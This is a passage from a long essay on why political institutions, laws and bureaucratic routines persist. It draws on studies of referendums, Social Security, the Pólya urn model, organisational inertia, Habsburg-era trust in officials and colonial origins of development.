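The vote may make less difference in the long run for proposals that win easily, because they would probably have passed eventually. Some states require more than a simple majority, so a measure can narrowly fail there with well over half the vote. In those states, Freitas-Groff found a broadly similar pattern, with weak evidence that failed measures were more likely to pass later, especially in the first decade. In a simulation added to the later version of the paper, the effect after a century was about 25% smaller for proposals with more than 55% support.

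Supporters of a failed policy may also find a loose substitute for it. Campaigners who lose a vote on farm animal welfare, for example, might persuade the legislature to shrink the livestock industry by some other means. Freitas-Groff counted direct replacements as versions of the original policy, but he could have missed looser ones. He thinks the resulting error is small, because substitutes should be easier to find in some fields than in others, yet persistence hardly varied by topic. His measure also covers only what the law provides, so a ban that officials have stopped enforcing would still count as in force, although it no longer serves its function.

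Persistence is weaker for policies that politicians can bargain up or down. A legislature that rejects a 5% tax can settle on 3% a few years later, whereas a proposal to abolish the death penalty leaves less room for compromise. In case studies of Congress, Freitas-Groff found that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, and his results for taxes were similar. In both cases, whether the original proposal passed might eventually have no effect on whether some version of the policy exists.

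*Redistribution Through Tax Relief* (2020) provides separate evidence from close municipal votes on whether to exceed property tax limits. In the long run, towns that narrowly approved such a measure collected no more tax than towns that narrowly rejected one, and they seem to have collected slightly less. Adopting a particular tax measure may therefore have little lasting effect on a town's total taxes, because the town can adjust its other taxes or vote again.

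Washington's income tax shows how slow such a compromise can be. In November 2026 the state's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household incomes above $1 million, which opponents are still fighting in court (Bramwell, *Voters Upheld Washington 'Millionaires Tax.' Will Courts Do the Same?*, 2026). Anyone tracking the 1932 proposal would have to decide whether a tax on only the richest households counts as a version of it. If it does, the state took nine decades to put its earlier decision into law.

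### Federal programmes and changes in Congress

*After Enactment*, a 2010 study by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, gives more weight to elections. It followed domestic programmes that Congress had created since 1971 and found that a programme was more likely to end when the partisan make-up of Congress had shifted away from that of the Congress that enacted it. Lewis had found a similar pattern among agencies.

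This result is compatible with the finding that most adopted policies last a century, because the two studies made different comparisons. Berry, Burden and Howell compared existing programmes to see which ended sooner, while Freitas-Groff compared policies that passed with policies that failed. A programme can be vulnerable to elections and still be much more likely to exist than if Congress had initially rejected it.

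Elections can also have a large relative effect on a small risk. Suppose a policy has a 0.2% chance of ending each year under a friendly majority and a 0.4% chance under a hostile one. About 82% of such policies would survive a century of friendly majorities, compared with about 74% over a century in which hostile majorities governed half the time.

The kind of policy probably matters too. A state ban stays in force until someone repeals it, while many federal programmes need new money from Congress every year. Legislators must therefore revisit those programmes even after public interest has faded, and a new majority can cut one without first putting it on the agenda. If policies last because attention fades, programmes that depend on annual funding should be less secure. Their budgets are also easy to bargain over, and Freitas-Groff found the weakest persistence among policies where bargaining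 is easy. A direct test would compare close votes in Congress on spending programmes with close votes on rules that need no annual funding.

Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern of persistence in Congressional legislation and in referendums outside the United States, so the difference cannot simply be between voters and legislatures. But those samples were much smaller and covered shorter periods, and a substantial difference between kinds of policy could have gone undetected.

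Even if changes in Congress end many programmes, policy may not keep up with public opinion. A small swing in votes, often caused by the economy or an unpopular president, can transfer control of Congress. The new majority may then close a programme its opponents created, even though voters' views of it have not changed.

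## Why institutions become costly to change

Freitas-Groff attributed the persistence of state policies mainly to fading attention. If that is right, a 50-year-old policy may be no harder to repeal than a five-year-old one once somebody tries. The stronger claim in theories of path dependence is that institutions become harder to change as people adapt to them. If so, age itself protects institutions, and hazard rates fall with age partly for that reason, not only because the fragile institutions have already ended.

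Many writers use "path dependence" loosely, to mean that earlier events affect later ones. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, objected that this means little more than "history matters." He kept the term for processes in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. According to *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, the looser usage has led researchers to find path dependence in too many institutions. An institution that lasts only because the problem it addresses has lasted is not path dependent in Pierson's sense, since a government starting from scratch would create it again.

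### The Pólya urn

The standard illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. After another red it is 3/4. The probability that the first ten draws are all red is

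1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11

compared with 1/1,024 for ten heads from a fair coin.

After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black. More generally, after n draws, every number of red draws from zero to n is equally likely. The long-run share of red balls is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%.

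In any single run, however, the share settles down. The first draw moves the share of red from 50% to either 67% or 33%. Once the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 black, the next draw moves it only to 60.4% or 59.4%. Nor does the share tend to return to 50%. If r of the N balls are red, the expected share after the next draw is

(r/N) × (r + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − r/N) × r/(N + 1) = r/N

which is the same as the current share.

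Early interventions therefore matter far more than late ones. Adding one red ball at the start raises the expected long-run share of red from 50% to 67%, but adding it when the urn holds 50 balls of each colour raises that share to only 50.5%. The economist W. Brian Arthur, who used such models to study competing technologies, similarly concluded that subsidies are more likely to change which technology wins if they come early.

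The urn is a poor guide to politics in some respects. Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, called this kind of model "both too contingent and too deterministic". It is too contingent because a country's existing parties, classes and laws usually make some options much more likely than others from the start. It is too deterministic because people who lose a political fight do not disappear, as a failed firm does. They may wait for conditions to change, or work within the institution and try to turn it to their own ends.

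### Where increasing returns come from

In the urn model, drawing a colour makes it more likely to come up again, but the model doesn't explain why anything in society should behave that way. Arthur's explanation was increasing returns, meaning that the benefits of an arrangement grow as more people adopt it or adapt to it. He identified four sources of these returns in technology, and the economic historian Douglass North argued that all four also apply to institutions. A public pension scheme can illustrate them.

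- **Set-up costs.** The government has to create a record of every worker's earnings and a system for collecting contributions. Once it has them, it pays only to maintain them, while a replacement scheme may need new ones.
- **Learning.** Officials get better at running the scheme, and employers and workers learn how to use it.
- **Coordination.** Employers design their own pensions to top up the public one, so the public scheme becomes more useful to each firm as other firms and insurers build around it.
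- **Expectations.** Workers who expect a public pension save less for themselves. They then need the pension more, which makes the government less likely to withdraw it.

In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) gave expectations a central role because they let people coordinate without anyone directing them. He also compared an organisation's internal codes and channels of communication to long-lasting equipment. An organisation that discards them has to develop new ones before it can work properly again.

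North thought increasing returns were strongest in groups of institutions that depend on each other. Replacing a public pension might also mean rewriting tax law and thousands of employers' pension schemes, so how hard an institution is to change depends partly on how many others people have adapted to it.

Increasing returns can entrench harmful institutions as well as useful ones. As North put it, if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. They will then have a reason to oppose any reform that makes their skills worthless.

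### Why politics might strengthen the effect

Pierson argued that increasing returns are especially common in politics and harder to escape there than in markets. A worker who dislikes her employer can look for another job on her own, but to change a law she dislikes, she has to persuade many other people to act with her. Everyone who would benefit from a better law gets it whether or not they campaigned, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A campaign also takes a lot of money and effort to start, and joining it makes sense only if enough other people seem likely to join. Parties and interest groups that have already overcome these problems have a large advantage over new ones.

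As evidence, Pierson cited Theda Skocpol's research on 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled at least 1% of the population (or half that, for associations open to only one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it at the end of the 1990s. The sample includes only associations that had become very large, so it cannot show how often new ones fail. It also does not show that increasing returns kept the large ones going.

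Political power can also reinforce itself. A party that wins a narrow majority can redraw electoral districts or weaken the unions that fund its opponents, which makes its next victory easier. If the imbalance becomes great enough, the weaker side may stop contesting the rules, and an observer could mistake its silence for consent.

Performance is harder to judge in politics than in business. A firm can see from its profits that something is wrong, but no single number measures how well a school system or an army is doing. The results of a policy may take decades to appear and may have several causes, and people tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe. A government may therefore keep a bad institution because nobody can show it is bad, whereas a firm that made a comparable mistake would probably lose customers to a competitor.

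These are good reasons to expect increasing returns in politics, but they don't show how large the effect is. The evidence from laws and agencies is mixed. Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies gained support as they aged, and Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure rises for several years before it falls. Change probably becomes most difficult over time in institutions that people organise their lives or businesses around, and many state laws and small agencies are not like that.

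### Four explanations of why institutions continue

When an institution becomes harder to change, the reason may differ from case to case. In *Path dependence in historical sociology*, Mahoney (2000) distinguished four explanations of how institutions reproduce themselves after their original causes have gone. Each implies a different way for the institution to end.

| Explanation | Why the institution continues | What would have to fail |
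|---|---|---|
| Utility | People think that keeping it serves them better than switching | The balance of costs and benefits, because an alternative improves or people learn that they had misjudged it |
| Functional role | A wider system depends on the task it performs | The system's need for that task, or for this institution to perform it |
| Power | A group that benefits is strong enough to protect it | That group's advantage over those who would gain from change |
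| Legitimacy | People believe that it is right or appropriate | That belief |

The same event can end one institution and leave another untouched, depending on why each was kept. Suppose researchers show that a licensing rule for hairdressers raises prices without making customers safer. The study might persuade legislators to repeal the rule if they kept it because they thought it was useful. It will make little difference if they kept the rule because licensed hairdressers lobby for it, since the hairdressers already know they benefit from the higher prices.

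When an institution serves a function, the task is better protected than the organisation that performs it. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the core railroad work to a new board. An institution protected by power can also outlast its original protectors' interest in it. Thelen gives the example of job classifications in American industry, which employers introduced to control workers. Unions could not abolish the classifications, so they attached their own rules to them, and eventually they were defending the system against the employers.

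An institution can have several of these supports at once, so losing one may not end it. This makes the explanations hard to test in hindsight, because a historian can usually find some support that weakened before the institution ended. A fair test would identify what sustains an institution while it still exists, then check whether it survives losing that support.

### Beneficiaries and veto points

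The beneficiaries of a rule are easiest to organise when each has a lot to lose. Suppose a rule transfers $100 million a year from 100 million taxpayers to 1,000 firms. Each taxpayer loses one dollar a year and each firm gains $100,000. The firms can afford lobbyists to defend the rule, while hardly any taxpayer would spend an afternoon opposing it to save a dollar. The rule might survive even if it did more harm than good overall.

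Beneficiaries can also protect a rule more easily when there are more veto points, which are stages at which somebody can block a change. In the United States, a bill to repeal a law can fail in a committee, in either house of Congress or through a presidential veto. A bill with an independent 80% chance of passing each of five stages would have only a 33% chance of passing them all. Real stages are not independent, because one party may control several of them, as in the periods of unified government that Lewis found so dangerous for agencies.

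Politicians sometimes make institutions hard to change deliberately. Terry Moe, a political scientist whom Pierson quotes, argued that the people who design an agency know their opponents may soon control it, so they may make it so hard to change that even they cannot control it. Obstacles to change can also benefit nearly everyone, as when a king gives parliament control of taxation and his subjects become more willing to invest. But Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, warned against assuming that institutions generally benefit nearly everyone. Some exist because one group had the power to impose them on another.

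Veto points protect the status quo whether or not anyone has adapted to it. They make programmes hard to create and hard to abolish, and they can protect a year-old law as effectively as a century-old one. A country with many veto points may therefore have long-lasting institutions even if those institutions have not become harder to replace over time.

### How the costs built up for Social Security

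Social Security, the US public pension, combines nearly all of these obstacles. Congress created it in 1935, and monthly pensions began in 1940. It is largely pay-as-you-go, so contributions from today's workers pay the pensions of today's retirees. *Three Routes to Pension Reform* (2012) describes pension schemes as long-term contracts between generations, with strong built-in inertia.

If a government replaces a pay-as-you-go pension scheme with individual savings accounts, it still owes pensions to everyone who has already contributed. Today's workers would have to pay for those pensions through taxes while also saving for their own retirement. This double payment grows as the scheme ages.

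In a simplified scheme, the same number of people start work each year, work for 40 years and spend 20 years in retirement. Each year of contributions earns one fortieth of a full pension. If the government closes the scheme but honours what people have earned, it owes the following amounts, ignoring interest and wage growth.

| Age of the scheme when it closes | Pensions owed, in years of spending by a fully developed scheme |
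|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 |
| 10 years | 10 |
| 20 years | 18 |
| 40 years | 28 |
| 60 years | 30 |

Five years after the scheme starts, the government owes about as much as a fully developed scheme would spend in five years. After 40 years it owes nearly six times as much. The debt then levels off, because by 60 years everyone in the scheme has contributed since the start of their career. The cost of leaving therefore rises fastest in the first few decades.

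Social Security gained legitimacy as it became harder to change. Its payroll tax encouraged people to think of their pensions as earned. President Franklin Roosevelt said in 1941 that, because of this tax, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

By 1981 Social Security had about 36 million beneficiaries. When the Reagan administration proposed cuts for people about to retire early, the Senate rejected them 96 to 0. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed letting younger workers put part of their payroll tax into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but neither voted on the plan.

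Pierson's 1994 book on the Reagan and Thatcher governments compares the United States with Britain. In 1985 Thatcher's government proposed abolishing an earnings-related state pension that had begun only in 1978. After strong opposition, it instead cut the scheme's future benefits sharply and paid people to move to private pensions, which was still a far bigger change than Reagan achieved. One explanation is that workers had built up few rights in seven years, but Britain also has fewer veto points than the United States. The basic state pension, which dated from 1948, helps to separate the two explanations. Thatcher's government faced the same veto points there but kept the scheme, although it stopped raising the pension in line with wages.

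Institutions can change even when the costs are high. In 1981 Chile put new workers into private accounts instead of a pension system that dated from the 1920s, and used general government revenue to pay the pensions it had already promised. Chile was then a military dictatorship, so opponents had few ways to block the reform. Some other governments later made similarly large changes, but many kept their pay-as-you-go schemes and adjusted contributions, benefits or retirement ages (Brooks and Weaver 2005).

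### Whether anyone can profit from a better alternative

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that path dependence often does harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they pointed out that an early choice with lasting effects may not be a mistake, or may be one that nobody could have foreseen. Economists have reason to worry only if people fail to adopt a better alternative that is known and worth its full cost, including the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that this should be rare, because anyone who spots such an opportunity can profit from it.

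Suppose firms are choosing between two towns. The first few firms would earn more in town A, but a large group of firms would earn more in town B. If each firm looks only at its immediate profit, they will all choose A. But a landowner in B can offer cheap leases to the first arrivals and recover the cost from higher rents later. A company that owns a patent can similarly subsidise a new technology until enough people use it.

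Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the most famous examples of harmful lock-in. One was the victory of VHS over Betamax, supposedly the better video format. Betamax had about a two-year head start in the United States, but VHS overtook it within months because its tapes could record for longer, and product tests found no consistent difference in picture quality. Another was the QWERTY keyboard, which many writers considered much slower than August Dvorak's design. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) noted that much of this belief rested on a US Navy study that Dvorak himself had supervised.

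Pierson replied that this argument has limited force in politics. Nobody can patent a better constitution or charge the people who benefit from it. Politicians also have less reason than investors to care about the distant future, because the burdens of reform usually come before the next election and the benefits after it. In 1981, Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, dismissed Social Security's long-term finances as "some other guy's problem" when an adviser raised them.

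Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to switch at once. Sweden, for example, moved its traffic from the left to the right side of the road on a single morning in 1967. Pierson accepted that governments can manage such changes when the main difficulty is coordination, but he was less hopeful about cases where switching itself is expensive.

Liebowitz and Margolis conceded in 1998 that politics has no complete equivalent of the entrepreneur who gets rich by selling a better solution. They were therefore less confident that law and government avoid harmful lock-in, though they did not think it was inevitable. When American states began to allow limited liability companies, for example, the first version of a legal provision was not especially likely to become the standard one.

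Social Security supports Pierson's point about incentives. Even if private accounts would make future workers richer, nobody could buy out the existing scheme and keep the gain. A president who made the change would impose the double payment on current voters, while many of those who gained would be too young to vote. Keeping Social Security may not be a mistake, however, because economists disagree about whether the switch would still be worthwhile after paying everything the scheme already owes. If it would not, Social Security is costly to leave but is not an example of harmful lock-in.

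Social Security's funding gap gets harder to close the longer Congress waits, because fewer years remain over which to spread tax increases or benefit cuts. Since the 1990s, the program's trustees have projected that its reserves will run out, usually at some point in the 2030s, and Congress has still not agreed on a remedy. It did agree on one in 1983, but only once the deadline fell within its members' own terms of office, when the main fund was within months of being unable to pay full benefits. Part of that remedy was to raise the retirement age from 65 to 67, starting about 20 years later.

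Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that an earlier agreement was never available, because the political obstacles to reaching it were too great. But if any political obstacle can make an alternative count as unavailable, almost any institution that survives will look worth keeping, and the claim that harmful lock-in is rare becomes close to true by definition. Pierson accepts that reformers should consider only changes they could make, but explaining why an institution has lasted still requires knowing what the obstacles are and who put them there.

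## How bureaucratic routines outlast the people and purposes behind them

A routine is a repeated pattern of action through which an organisation does its work and preserves the knowledge of how to do it. Social Security has millions of pensioners with a reason to defend it, but many routines in government offices have no such defenders. They can persist anyway. Officials may keep asking for a second signature long after everyone who chose the procedure has left, because that is how the office handles a case.

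### How a routine stores knowledge and settles conflict

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) compares an organisation's routines to a person's skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how. In a benefits office, one clerk may check applications, another verify incomes and a supervisor authorise payments. None of them needs to know the whole procedure, only their own part and which document should prompt them to start. The office's knowledge of how to pay a claim lies more in these connected habits than in its manual, and the staff preserve it by using it. If they stopped paying a certain kind of claim for ten years, they might have to work out much of the procedure again.

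This helps explain why a routine survives changes of staff. People usually leave one at a time, so a newcomer joins colleagues who still do their own parts. They send her the files her predecessor received and complain if she returns them in the wrong state. She can learn the job thoroughly without learning why the office does it that way.

Routines also settle conflict. Managers want more cases processed and clerks want a bearable workload, and the usual procedure is a compromise between them, which Nelson and Winter called a truce. Changing even a useless step can reopen the dispute. If the office dropped its income check, the clerk who does it might lose her job, and her colleagues would want to know who would take the blame for overpayments. A manager may reasonably decide to accept a few wasted minutes per case to avoid the quarrel.

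Officials also have their own reasons to follow a procedure without reconsidering it. James March and Johan Olsen, in *Rediscovering Institutions* (1989), distinguished a logic of consequences from a logic of appropriateness. Under a logic of consequences, a person compares the likely results of each option and picks the best. Under a logic of appropriateness, an official asks what kind of situation she is in, what her role is, and what someone in that role should do. She may have to think hard about which rule applies, but she doesn't ask whether the rule is good. Without this habit, an office could hardly treat thousands of cases alike. But a rule can stop serving its purpose without anyone noticing, because officials don't need to think about the purpose to apply the rule.

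It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which logic an official is following. She may refuse an incomplete application because she thinks refusing is her duty, or because she expects a reprimand if she accepts it. Relaxing the penalties would change her behaviour only in the second case.

### How a form can lose its reason

*Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) describes the origin of one such procedure. Feldman spent about 1,750 hours over four years with the staff who ran student housing at a large American university. At the end of each year, the staff inspected students' rooms and charged for any damage, often after the students had left. Parents paid the bills readily, sometimes through a secretary. The parents' readiness to pay bothered the directors of the residence halls, who thought that teaching students to look after a room was part of their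 job.

One director therefore created an inventory of each room's furniture and its condition. Students and resident staff filled it in together at the start of the year and went through it again before the students moved out, so they had to face the damage they had done. Other directors began to copy the system in the second year of Feldman's study, and all of them were using it by the end.

Her study was too short for anyone to have forgotten that the inventories were meant to teach students responsibility, but over a longer period people easily could. An inventory lists beds and broken mirrors and need not state its purpose. Suppose that over the next 15 years the original directors retire and the accounts office comes to rely on the inventories to support its bills. A new director who asks what they are for would be told that they recover the cost of repairs, which the old system already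 did well. If she is short of staff, she might have cleaners complete the form after the students leave. The form would survive, and increasing returns might make it harder to abolish as more offices used it, but it would no longer do what its inventor wanted.

The historian Elting Morison retold a story about soldiers who kept up a routine without knowing its purpose. Early in the Second World War, an expert trying to speed up a British gun crew noticed that two of the men stood motionless for three seconds whenever the gun fired. Nobody could explain why until an old colonel realised that they were standing as if holding horses, which trucks had long since replaced. Morison got the story second-hand, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

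### What the people who perform a routine can change

Feldman went to the housing office to find out why routines stay the same. She chose annual procedures that involved many people because she expected those to change least, but most of them changed substantially during her study.

Moving students into their halls was one example of a routine that changed. About 10,000 students arrived at a dozen halls over three days, and the traffic jams left families angry. An administrator arranged with the city police to make the nearby streets one-way, and gave each car 30 minutes to unload. Once the traffic was moving, the staff dealt with the carpet sellers blocking the entrances by finding them another place to trade. Feldman concluded that people change routines in response to how the last round went. Even without a crisis, they may see that it fell short of what they wanted, or that it has made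 something new possible.

Feldman and Pentland's later paper, *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, separates the general idea of a routine (its ostensive aspect) from the particular actions of the people who carry it out (its performative aspect). Everyone in an office recognises the idea of hiring, but each year's hiring involves different people and problems, and what those people do can change what their colleagues think hiring involves. On this view, routines are a source of change as well as stability.

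The housing study is good evidence that routines can change from within, but it can't show how often they do. It covers a single organisation with unusually committed staff, and Feldman chose work in which they had discretion. Whether a routine has changed also depends on how one describes it. The office overhauled its hiring during the study, but candidates still applied, went through screening and interviews, and received offers or rejections. Researchers who count agency closures face the same difficulty when deciding whether a reorganised agency is still the same one.

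The housing staff could redesign their forms, reorder their tasks and divide the work differently. They had much less control over anything that depended on people outside the office. They needed the city's approval to redirect traffic, and when the athletic department scheduled a football game for the Saturday when students usually began to arrive, they had to change the move-in dates.

Rank mattered within the office too. Hall directors used to choose their own student staff, and liked to mix different kinds of people. One hall hired a student known for partying, partly because he would get on with residents the other staff found hard to reach. Central administrators then introduced a common screening process, which produced more uniform candidates. Many directors disliked the result, but they could now hire only people who had passed the screening.

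The clerk in the benefits office is in a similar position. She can choose the order of her questions and how much to help someone who has lost a document. She can't change the legal income limit, leave out information the payments office needs, or decide the check is no longer worth making. So the people best placed to notice that a rule has lost its purpose often can't remove it, though they may be able to soften its effects.

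### Why rigid organisations might survive

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), argued that rigidity is partly a by-product of success. Clients and funders prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. A healthcare provider, for example, may have to show that its doctors used accepted treatments. To do this year after year, it needs a stable structure, which it achieves by formalising its goals and standardising its routines. These also make it slow to change. If unreliable organisations fail sooner, most of the survivors will be rigid, even if nobody wanted them to be.

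Hannan and Freeman also expected reorganisation to be dangerous. An organisation that changes its core features, such as its stated goals or lines of authority, has to develop new routines and is less reliable while it does so. For a time its risk of failure resembles that of a new organisation, so it may fail before it benefits from a change that would have improved it. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) drew this argument as a causal diagram in which inertia makes attempts at core change less likely and each attempt makes failure more likely.

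In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) derived formally that selection raises the median level of inertia in a closed population over time, much as a group's average hazard falls when its fragile members disappear. This selection pressure is stronger when an organisation's parts depend on each other in intricate ways that are hard to see.

Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, tested whether adapting endangers public bodies. They followed 142 independent US federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, 74 of which ended. They used the official government manual to record when each agency added purposes to its mission statement or removed them. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times.

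Changing an agency's mission had no significant effect on its survival overall, but the timing of the change seemed to matter a great deal. The table compares the estimated hazard for agencies that changed their mission shortly before or after a new law affecting them with the hazard for otherwise similar agencies that did not.

| When the agency changed its mission | Hazard of termination, as a multiple |
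|---|---|
| Two years before the law | 4.06 |
| One year before | 7.43 |
| In the same year | 3.58 or 8.75, depending on the model |
| One year after | 0.23 (at best marginally significant) |
| Two years after | 0.12 |

Boin and colleagues concluded that agencies do best when they wait for legislators to act and then adapt. They suggested that an unprompted change may attract political attention or make an agency look troubled. But leaders might also rewrite an agency's mission because they see Congress turning against it, in which case the danger came before the change. Boin and colleagues did not measure political support, so they cannot rule this out.

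The estimates also rest on very few cases. The study's summary statistics imply that mission changes made a year before a law account for about 50 of its 4,885 agency-years and about five terminations. Agencies that changed two years after a law seem to have ended at about the average rate, roughly one termination in 60 agency-years. The protective effect in the table appears only after the model adjusts for other factors, including mission changes at other times. Boin and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that changing early is risky, but little evidence that waiting is safe.

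Their result only partly supports Hannan and Freeman, since stated goals are a core feature and changing them was not dangerous in general. It is less informative about routines, because an agency can change its mission without changing how its staff work, or the reverse.

### Trust in officials across the old Habsburg border

Officials' habits might even have effects after their state has collapsed. The Habsburg Empire governed much of central and eastern Europe until it broke up at the end of the First World War. Historians have described its bureaucracy as fairly honest and hard-working, and generally better than those of the neighbouring Ottoman and Russian empires. In *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!*, Becker, Boeckh and colleagues asked whether people in its former territory still trust local officials more than people outside it do.

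The study used a 2006 survey of households in 17 countries, covering the empire's successor states and their neighbours. Comparing whole countries would have mixed the empire's influence with everything else that differs between, say, Austria and Bulgaria, so the main comparison used five countries that the old border runs through: Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro. Within each country, it compared people in communities up to 200 km apart on opposite sides of the border, adjusting for education, religion, language, wealth and whether people lived in towns. Communities on both sides had shared a national government for generations.

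People on the former Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and were less likely to bribe them. A separate survey found that firms on that side also trusted the courts more. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, an economics website, the difference did not extend to trust in the president, parliament or other people. This pattern fits an effect of dealing with local officials, and makes it less likely that people on the Habsburg side were simply more trusting.

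The researchers also checked whether trust merely rises from east to west. They moved the border 100 km in either direction and found no effect there. The two sides of the real border also didn't differ significantly in altitude, medieval city size or access to medieval trade routes. These checks make the result more credible, but they can't show that the two sides had equally honest officials before Habsburg rule, since nobody surveyed trust at the time.

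The border also separated the Habsburgs from other empires, so the gap could come from better Habsburg government or from worse government on the other side. Becker and colleagues found similar results when they compared Habsburg areas only with formerly Ottoman ones, but that comparison can't separate the two explanations either.

Another weakness is the width of the comparison, since two towns 200 km apart can differ in many ways that a survey does not record. Some present-day institutions also follow the old Habsburg border. Much of Serbia's former Habsburg territory is now the autonomous province of Vojvodina, which has its own government, although Serbia's courts and police are national. Other doubts apply to historical studies of this kind in general, because nearby places tend to be alike for many reasons.

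Wars and forced migrations moved large numbers of people across the region in the 20th century. If newcomers kept their old attitudes, the difference at the border should have shrunk, so its survival is more striking. But migration could also have created a difference if the people who moved to one side were already more trusting than those who moved to the other.

Because so many families moved, the researchers doubted that parents alone had passed on these attitudes. They suggested that continuing contact within local communities, what schools taught, and the quality of officials could also have played a part, but left the question open. The length of Habsburg rule made no systematic difference. The researchers considered this consistent with theories in which a short exposure is enough to have a lasting effect, though it fits poorly with the idea that trust builds slowly through repeated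 good experiences.

Officials and citizens could each have kept the pattern going. New recruits may have learned from honest colleagues. Citizens who expected honesty may have offered fewer bribes, giving officials less opportunity to become corrupt. One way to test these explanations would be to follow police officers who transfer across the old border. If they take fewer bribes after moving to the Habsburg side, their new colleagues or the local public must be influencing them. If their behaviour stays the same, the difference probably comes from whom each police force recruits and how it trains them.

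## Colonial institutions and inherited legal systems

Economists attribute larger effects to colonial rule than differences in trust in local courts. Since the late 1990s they have traced differences in national income, children's growth, crop yields and stock markets to rules that Europeans imposed, in one case more than four centuries ago. Governments abolished most of those rules long before anyone measured their effects. Economists still dispute how large the effects are and how they persisted.

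### From settler deaths to present-day income

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) estimates how much secure property rights raise a country's income. Rich countries protect property better than poor ones, but that may only be because they can afford better courts, or because something else, such as climate, affects both income and property rights. The paper therefore uses the rate at which Europeans died of disease in each colony as an instrumental variable.

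Their argument starts with where Europeans could live. In the Sierra Leone Company's first year, 1792–93, 72% of its European settlers died. Newspapers reported such figures, so potential settlers knew about them. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly.

Where Europeans settled in large numbers, they demanded the rights they knew from home. Former convicts in Australia campaigned for jury trials and elected representatives, and Britain eventually granted both. Colonial powers set up what Acemoglu and colleagues call extractive states in places where Europeans could not settle, with King Leopold's Congo the extreme case. These states had few checks on officials and existed mainly to transfer wealth to the coloniser.

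These arrangements then outlasted colonial rule. At independence, a new elite that inherited an extractive state could pay to build better institutions or use the existing ones to enrich itself, and the smaller the elite, the larger each member's share. In the settler colonies, courts and legislatures had already been paid for, and people who had invested in farms and businesses wanted to keep the protection these institutions gave them. Present-day institutions in turn affect income because people invest less when the government might seize what they build.

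Some of the historical examples show revival rather than continuity. Guatemala brought back forced labour to supply its coffee growers and kept it until 1945, and Mobutu reinstated it in Zaire. A government that revives an old practice may be copying its predecessors, or it may share their reasons for coercion.

### How strong each link is

The main sample contains 64 former colonies. Acemoglu and colleagues measured present-day institutions using a risk-rating firm's scores, from zero to ten, for how well each country protected investors against expropriation, averaged over 1985 to 1995. Most of the death rates are for European soldiers in the 19th century. The table shows the share of the variation between countries that each link in the argument explains on its own.

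| Link | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Settler mortality to the European share of the population in 1900 | 31% |
| European share to limits on the executive in 1900 | 46% |
| Limits on the executive in 1900 to protection against expropriation, 1985–95 | 20% |
| Protection against expropriation to income per person in 1995 | 54% |

The evidence is weakest on persistence. Limits on the executive in 1900 explain only a fifth of the variation in how well countries protected property at the end of the century. The measure is crude, because every country that was still a colony in 1900 received the lowest possible score, but scores from each country's first year of independence explain no more of the variation. Colonial institutions seem to have influenced later ones, but a country's institutions in 1900 were a poor guide to its institutions 90 years later.

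Settler mortality by itself explains 27% of the variation in protection against expropriation. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of mortality goes with a score 0.61 points lower. A doubling of mortality therefore goes with a score about 0.423 points lower, and the estimates imply that it also goes with income about 33% lower, or 0.397 lower on a logarithmic scale. If mortality affects income only through institutions, the effect of one point of protection must be

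0.397 / 0.423 = 0.94

on that scale, which means that each extra point multiplies income by about 2.6. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that raising Nigeria's score to Chile's could increase its income as much as sevenfold in the long run. Chile was in fact more than 11 times as rich.

The calculation fails if the diseases that killed Europeans also keep countries poor today. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that malaria and yellow fever did far less harm to adults who had grown up with them. In Bengal and Madras, local troops serving with the British army died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000 a year, compared with 70 to 170 for British troops. Adjusting for present-day malaria lowered the estimated effect of institutions on income from 0.94 to 0.69, which was still statistically significant. Among African countries alone, however, the link between mortality and institutions was considerably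 weaker, and the effect on income was no longer significant.

### The dispute over the death rates

Albouy (2012), in his comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, argued that much of the mortality series was unreliable. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a death rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had assigned the other 36 rates from places they judged to have similar diseases.

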